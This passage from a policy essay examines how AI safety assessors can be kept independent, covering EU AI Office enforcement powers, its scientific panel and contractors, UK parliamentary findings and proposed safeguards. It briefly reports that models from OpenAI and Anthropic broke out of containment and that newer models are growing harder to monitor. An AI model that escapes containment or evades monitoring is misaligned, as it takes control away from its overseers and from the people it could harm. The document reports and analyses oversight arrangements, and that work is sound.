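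The bluntness may also be partly due to Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Because he helps lead both, their similar conclusions about loss of control are not fully independent. He has the final say over the report but is one of forty members of the panel. One person with the final say can reach a clear conclusion even when the advisers are divided, but the report's balance then depends on that person's judgement. The panel's members can correct one another, though they may also leave out what they can't agree on, as critics feared the Danish lay panels did.

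Bimber's theory applies better to the UN panel than to the International AI Safety Report. No single government can end the panel, and doing so would probably take a majority of the Assembly. Britain is the report's only commissioner and could withdraw its secretariat, even though many other governments advise on the text. The UN panel's weak point is its funding, because it serves the whole Assembly but has named only three governments and one private fund as donors.

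It is still unclear how much the governments' nominees changed Bengio's report. Their suggestions may have corrected mistakes, softened awkward findings or made no difference. Bengio could help settle this by publishing the drafts with the nominees' comments and the writers' replies.

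## The EU's AI Office, its scientific panel and its contractors

The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had powers since 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act against providers, the companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand access to a provider's models, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its yearly sales. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have no legal right to see a company's models, and AISI can test Heron only if its developer agrees.

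### What the office can demand

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) requires an order for access to state what the company must provide and by when. The order can cover the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the state of the system while testers use it. Testers can have every kind of access that the company's own staff have, or more. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a company can't comply by offering a connection too slow to use.

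The company may have to switch off logs of what the testers do. Otherwise Heron's developer could see which attacks on waterworks the testers were trying and block only those before the evaluation ended. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can provisionally keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings.

On paper, the office could therefore test Heron both with and without its safeguards. The main doubt is how early it could do so. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this puts a company's own testing outside the office's powers. If they are right, the office might get Heron's weights once the model is on sale in Europe but would have no right to them in the months before, when AISI does much of its work.

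### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies.

A more specific inquiry concerned the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. An assessor without legal powers could only have asked the companies to cooperate voluntarily again.

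The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open that month or in January. So the Commission had not yet required either company to give its testers access to a model, and its inquiry still relied on the companies' own answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the Act's most demanding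 duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

The office may not have enough people to do much checking. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism within Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

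### Sixty experts

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses up to 60 people after a public call. If suitable candidates apply, each EU country has between one and three nationals on the panel, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They recommend a chair and vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat.

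During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule does not cover earlier jobs, even one that ended a month before the term began. But members must declare any interest, their own or a close relative's, that people could reasonably see as compromising their independence, and the secretariat must publish the declarations. The UN panel has no duty to publish declarations.

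The panel's independence from the Commission is weaker. A member who wants a second term has a reason to avoid displeasing the Commission. The regulation also provides fees for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for work that members start themselves. Salaried professors can probably afford some unpaid work, but it will be easier to find members to work on the office's priorities than on the panel's own.

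The Commission appointed all 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, almost nine months after applications closed. Most members work at universities. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Yoshua Bengio, who also helps lead both international assessments.

### The qualified alert

The panel's strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. The Act presumes that a model is that powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

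Any member can propose to prepare an alert, but at least 31 of the 60 must vote to send it. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the alert doesn't count as complete until the information arrives.

The office must give reasons when it refuses to request documents from a company on the panel's behalf, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for business secrets and the EU's "strategic interests", but the regulation does not mention alerts by name. So thirty-one experts could warn that Heron was dangerous, and the public might never learn that the office had done nothing.

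The panel also needs evidence before it can issue a warning. A member in charge of a task can ask for a company's documents if a third of the panel supports the request, but the AI Office decides whether the request is necessary. So the panel depends on the office for information, much as AISI depends on companies.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about the summer's incidents. It then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their initial work on subjects including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert. This is weak evidence of whether the panel is willing to send one, since the office already knew about the incidents.

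### Contractors who design the tests

In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help in assessing risks from general-purpose models, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Five of the six contracts each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm;
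- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires contractors to hold workshops with the AI Office, describe how a model could cause harm, and propose thresholds. They must also build test tools that only the Commission can see, so outsiders will have to trust the tools, as they do with CAISI's private programming test.

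The contractors thus help with framing as well as measurement. If the contractor for cyberattacks sets the threshold too high, Heron could stay below it even if the office tests honestly. The office takes part in the workshops and can object, but only if its staff know enough to spot the mistake.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won the first contract, according to SecureBio (2026). Its members include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI for biological tests. That experience is useful, but if the American and European tests share a mistake, comparing their results will not reveal it. The Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on sociotechnical risks with other organisations. It previously helped the office prepare its code of practice, which explains how companies can comply with the Act.

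### Checking their ties

The Commission can also appoint outsiders to evaluate a particular model on its behalf. It can choose them from the scientific panel, from a list of approved experts or through a tender. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also check for contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the strength of these checks depends largely on how strictly the Commission judges each case.

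The company being examined can object to the choice of expert, giving reasons. An objection could expose a conflict of interest, such as the expert's stake in a rival, but a company could also use one against a known critic. The Commission decides, and an objection justifies dismissal only if it clearly shows that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

These checks don't expressly cover contractors who only design risk models and tools. Any limits on those contractors' ties to AI companies come from the tender's terms and the EU's general procurement rules. Yet a contractor who sets the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous could help a company at least as much as one who runs the test.

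Companies also bring in their own outside evaluators, and the AI Office is developing a system to score these evaluators' qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the company's managerial, financial and operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026 and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The office chose these organisations partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them will presumably be scored under the system they helped refine.

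### The dispute over the code of practice

The code is voluntary, but much of the argument over what the Act requires in practice took place while the code was being drafted. Work began in September 2024 in four groups, each chaired by an independent expert, so people outside the companies led the discussions. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society took part, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

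Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that this had not been enough. They said technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process and had weakened the rules, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory describes a private meeting between Google and the Commission that January and accuses the organisers of sidelining civil society. In June, as the drafting neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati complained that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. Even a chair who weighed a company's comments fairly within a working group could not control what the company told the Commission elsewhere.

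On 4 June the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting of the code had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Technopolis worked on the code, but that alone doesn't show that the groups meant Technopolis. The groups also said that the Commission had not responded to their April criticism, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

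This is better evidence of access than of industry capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A researcher looking for capture could start by comparing the successive drafts with the companies' requests, although some of those requests may have corrected real mistakes. The companies had a bargaining advantage, because a voluntary code achieves little if the largest developers refuse to sign it.

In a separate complaint, a member of the European Parliament pointed out possible discrepancies between the code and the Act, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more clarity, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the code required less than the Act, the campaigners' case would be stronger, but they would still need to show that lobbying was the reason.

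### What legal access leaves out

| Decision | Who makes it in the EU |
|---|---|
| Question | The AI Office, with help from contractors; the panel can suggest topics and start alerts |
| Assessors | The Commission appoints the panel and outside evaluators, and selects contractors |
| Money | The EU, for the panel and the contractors |
| Access | The Commission can order it, though its right to unreleased models is in doubt |
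| Text | The panel writes its opinions; the secretariat publishes them, except for protected information |
| Continuation | The Act protects the office's powers; panel members need reappointment every two years |

A company that wants to sell models in Europe can't lawfully respond to a harsh report by denying the AI Office access to its next model. The AI Office therefore avoids much of the dependence on companies for access that weakens AISI. A company could still delay a European launch or face conflicting orders from Washington.

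The office also needs people who can run Heron from its weights, remove its safeguards and devise attacks that its developer hadn't expected. The office can hire contractors for this, but some of them may need AI companies' cooperation for their other research. The Commission's order would give such a contractor access to Heron, but the contractor's next project might still depend on the developer's goodwill.

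## Safeguards for independence and what they cost

The AI Act moved one of the six decisions, access, from the companies to the European Commission. Researchers, parliamentarians and the head of one AI company have proposed ways to move others. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually that it takes time or money, reduces the available expertise, or makes a company less willing to talk.

### A legal right to see the models

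In October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began an inquiry into AI safety by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from AISI and senior officials last (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

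The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the government's assessment differs from the company's. Even with access, AISI could find that the model Heron completes 30 attacks and the company could still launch it, so the committee also lists the lack of any power to halt a release.

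An access law needs a way to settle disputes about how much a company must show. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest one for independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies that would assess AI systems. The assessor would write down what it needs and why before testing starts. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbiter would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing, the assessor could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding it.

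The main difficulty for Britain is jurisdiction. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Parliament could forbid the sale of Heron in Britain until AISI had tested it, but the developer might simply launch elsewhere first. Launching elsewhere would be harder if several countries passed similar laws, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten others with institutes like AISI. A company forced to comply might also stop volunteering anything beyond the legal minimum. Parliament could reduce that risk by keeping the voluntary agreements and using the legal power only after a company refuses.

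The government has not committed itself. Before the report came out, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Governments normally have two months to answer a committee, the period stated on the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), so a reply is due in mid-January 2027. None seems to have appeared by early December. The closest thing to a reply is the four principles that Andy Burnham announced on 30 November. Byrne told him that they echoed the report, and they do include independent verification, but they include no legal requirement for a company to hand over a model.

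### A board that answers to parliament

A cross-party governing board, rather than ministers, could decide which questions AISI studies. The board might approve AISI's yearly programme and appoint its director, while staff kept control of the tests and the text of its reports. OTA's evenly divided board is a precedent.

Parliamentarians would probably ask AISI for different work. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence that AI used to profile prisoners has a disproportionate effect on people from ethnic minorities, and that other systems flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Ministers had told AISI in 2025 not to focus on bias, an instruction that a parliamentary board could have overruled.

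AISI handles secrets that OTA's board rarely needed to see, such as working attacks and unreleased products. One leak could give every company a reason to withhold its next model. Britain already lets a small committee of parliamentarians examine secret intelligence work. A few board members could have similar clearance, but the others would have to trust them.

Kalkar and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that it may be wise to shield the body that licenses assessors from political shifts and government salary caps. Their model is ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. Such a body could pay skilled staff more, but voters would have no way to remove a board that did the job badly.

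### Money from a common pool

The simplest financial safeguard is to promise an assessor several years of funding at once, as the Bundestag does for TAB. A minister who disliked one report could not cut the next year's budget in response. The promise would also protect an assessor whose work had become poor or out of date.

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require companies that pay for assessments to contribute to a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose the assessors and pay them as they completed each stage. Nobody would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

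Compulsory payment is not a new idea, as American drug companies have paid fees towards official reviews of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit rating industry before 2008 as an example of what can go wrong without compulsory payment. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another.

A voluntary fund would be a weaker safeguard than a mandatory one. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, through a legally separate trust. It initially put in $130 million to cover six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still needs Meta to add more.

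*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes private auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information, but is less definite about how they should be paid. It calls for standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and for compulsory disclosure of financial ties. It calls only for urgent exploration of alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Standard terms and disclosure would be easier to introduce than a compulsory fund, but an auditor could still lose a client by being strict.

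Pooling works less well when there are few payers. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the money, an assessor would have little reason to please any one of them, but the five could still lobby together for lower fees or milder rules. Some public money would help. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and has separate committees to oversee and review its research.

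### Letting someone else choose the assessor

In Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, assessors would bid for a job by submitting a testing plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would compare prices only among the bidders it judged competent. The company could object to an assessor with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The Gujarat results support this approach as part of a wider package of measures.

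American states have started to license or require assessors without going this far.

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Lets the state designate IVOs; developers need not use one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, by auditors financially independent of them |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Tries out up to five IVOs; verified companies can use the result as evidence in civil cases |
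| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed federal law) | Would require assessments of the largest developers every six months, by IVOs that the Commerce Department licenses |

Kalkar and colleagues' summary of these measures mentions no provision that takes the choice of assessor away from the company. Connecticut's legal benefit could attract volunteers, but it also gives companies a reason to look for a lenient assessor. The federal bill's licences are a safeguard against industry capture, but they would make it easier for an administration to politicise assessments, because the Commerce Department also houses CAISI.

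Independent assignment also needs a reasonable number of independent assessors. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, that evaluators and company staff often share social networks and ideas about risk. Choosing at random among three firms would make little difference if many of their assessors were former colleagues of the company's staff.

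The assessors also have no agreed method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on the state of the art. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but a general-purpose model can do too many things in too many settings for anyone to make a similar list. Two equally independent assessors could therefore disagree about Heron, and its developer could call the harsher one's methods unsound.

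One response is to state how much an assessment can prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Kalkar and colleagues would license assessors for particular kinds of work and add requirements as methods improve.

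Both proposals would create work for people like those who wrote them. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR and Apollo Research, and Kalkar's co-authors work for organisations involved in evaluating AI. Their experience makes the details of their proposals more useful, but a legislature should also hear from people who don't expect to win the resulting contracts.

### A right to publish

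Byrne told Burnham in November, according to the transcript Byrne posted, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham's reply did not address the redactions. They may have protected real secrets, but readers can't tell because they can't see what was removed.

A guaranteed right to publish would give the assessor control of the text. The company would have a fixed time to correct factual errors and identify dangerous details, and an outside arbiter would rule on disputed cuts. Cuts would be allowed for instructions that could help an attacker, but not for results that were merely embarrassing. The assessor would state in the published version what kind of material was missing.

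The research proposals are more cautious. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full report to the company and the licensing body, and give the public a short statement of the scope, the overall result and its limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* would also allow summaries or redacted versions for outsiders. Under either plan, most readers would have to trust someone who had seen more of the report than they had.

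A stronger right to publish could also reduce the information an assessor can obtain. Engineers who expect their emails to appear in a report may put fewer worries in writing, and if access is voluntary, the company can refuse to let the assessor in. This safeguard therefore works best alongside a legal right of access.

### Limits on changing sides

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a cooling-off period for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. A tester who can't join Heron's developer for two years has less reason to impress it, and a former employee of the developer couldn't check a close colleague's work a month after leaving.

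Kalkar and colleagues would also exclude evaluators from a case if they or their immediate family directly owned shares in the company. Assessors could not sell the company advice or repairs either. This second rule could affect large consultancies such as Accenture, with which Anthropic announced a partnership on evaluation in September 2026. Matt Clifford's roles at both ARIA and Anthropic show why such rules sometimes need to require more than stepping aside from particular decisions.

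Banning staff from joining AI companies after they leave would make it harder for AISI to recruit, because it already pays less than those companies and the ban would rule out the best-paid next job. If ten people left each year and AISI paid each of them £100,000 a year during a two-year ban, it would eventually be paying 20 former staff a total of £2 million a year. A ban that covered only the companies whose models a person had tested would cost less, but there are so few frontier developers that it might still cover most of them.

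### Asking citizens what to test

A citizens' panel could help choose the question. Each year, randomly selected adults could question experts and write a list of concerns. AISI would then have to test each one or explain publicly why it hadn't. The duty to reply matters because the British government made only a vague promise to listen to "GM Nation?".

Kalkar and colleagues offer a reason for such a panel, though they do not propose one. They think developers' priorities have too much influence on what evaluators ask, so catastrophic risks crowd out more common harms. They point to a plan for testing AI in homes and workplaces with disabled people, who may notice failures there that laboratory tests would miss. A panel might similarly include someone who had worked at an old waterworks.

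Because a panel could not discuss a secret model and would take months to recruit, it would have to set a standing list of questions for every model instead of joining each evaluation. The organisers would influence that list through their choice of speakers, as they did in Denmark. Some people may prefer to leave the subject to specialists, and in one American survey 56% trusted independent experts to develop guardrails for AI. But experts would still answer the questions the panel chose.

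### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a company that assessors would examine, has also proposed outside checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for AI companies to slow down and acknowledged that people had previously accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out principles for legislation.

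AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026), which relays an Axios report, describes a plan that includes compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture.

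Sacks had made similar arguments in September. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. His suggestion doesn't prove that Anthropic arranged the resignation to change the law, though proof of that would be relevant evidence of intent.

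People with quite different politics worry about the companies' self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests the companies may want rules to keep out competitors. On 1 December Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, but by the next day leaders of other large AI companies were calling for limits too. Their support is ambiguous, because they may have seen either the same danger as Anthropic or the same advantage in regulation.

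By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, Sacks's charge is premature. Congress has not adopted the plan, so policy has not yet shifted towards Anthropic's interests. The most that anyone could show now is an attempt. Several kinds of evidence would strengthen the case:

- drafts showing that legislators moved a threshold at Anthropic's request, to a level that burdened its rivals without serving safety;
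- cost estimates showing that small developers would have to leave the market while Anthropic barely noticed the expense;
- internal documents in which Anthropic valued the rules as a barrier to competitors;
- a licensing scheme that favoured assessors with commercial ties to Anthropic.

However, a law that applied only to the largest developers, like the one in Illinois, would be a poor way to keep out small ones. The effect of the waiting period depends on who has to wait. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival and both had to wait 90 days with each new model, Anthropic would keep its lead, but if only Anthropic had to wait, the rival could catch up.

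A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress by October would, according to Kalkar and colleagues, have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A Heron attack that could poison 40 people and cause $300 million in damage would fall below both limits. This trigger could protect every large developer, including Anthropic, from intervention, and critics looking only for barriers to entry might miss that advantage. But a high trigger also has an innocent explanation, since legislators may be reluctant to let officials stop a product over smaller harms.

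Leaving safety to developers, as Sacks prefers, would not reduce their influence, because they would choose the tests and the testers and decide what to publish. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Trump administration and leading AI companies have endorsed a voluntary accord that takes a similar approach.

### Redesigning one evaluation

To see the trade-offs in a single contract, suppose Heron's developer hires a firm to test the model before launch, and the budget covers ten attempts at each of 100 kinds of attack. The right-hand column of the table shows the contract with most of the safeguards applied and the same budget.

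| Decision | Original terms | Redesigned terms |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the product as sold help amateurs attack waterworks? | The same question with and without safeguards, and with older equipment included |
| Assessors | The developer picks the firm | A fund administrator assigns it |
| Money | The developer pays for 1,000 attempts | A common fund pays for 1,000 attempts, 200 of them by a second team |
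| Access | Two weeks with the protected version | Four weeks with both versions |
| Text | The developer approves the report | The assessor publishes; an arbiter rules on disputed cuts |
| Continuation | One test | A new test after each major update |

The new terms allow both figures to be published, 30 successful attacks and 2. The developer can't reward a lenient firm with its next contract either, and the firm knows that a second team will repeat some of its work.

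But the main team now has 800 attempts to divide between two versions, which leaves four for each attack on each version. If an attack works once in ten tries, the team's chance of seeing it succeed at least once falls from 65% to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Restoring ten attempts per attack on each version, while keeping a fifth of the total for the second team, would take 2,500 attempts. That is two and a half times as many as the original test used, and it doesn't include the cost of the updates.

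The evaluation also takes longer. Choosing and vetting the assessor might take three weeks, testing four, the developer's comments two and the arbiter's decision one. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's releases at about two months, so the report on Heron could arrive after its successor is released. Vetting a list of assessors in advance would save perhaps two weeks. A ten-week evaluation would fit into Amodei's waiting period if it lasted 90 days, but not 60. The wait would delay the use of Heron to build another model, but not necessarily the sale of Heron.

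The developer's engineers may also become less frank. Under the old terms, an engineer might have phoned the tester about a worrying result, but now a lawyer might want to read the message first. The contract should at least let the assessor report a dangerous flaw to the developer immediately and record the date, so that the repair need not wait for the arbiter.

If no more money is available, testing the second version is probably worth more than hiring the second team, because otherwise nobody would learn about the 30 attacks. Dropping the second team would allow five attempts per attack on each version and raise the chance of seeing the rare one to about 41%. Nobody would then repeat the firm's work, so the administrator would need to choose the firm carefully.
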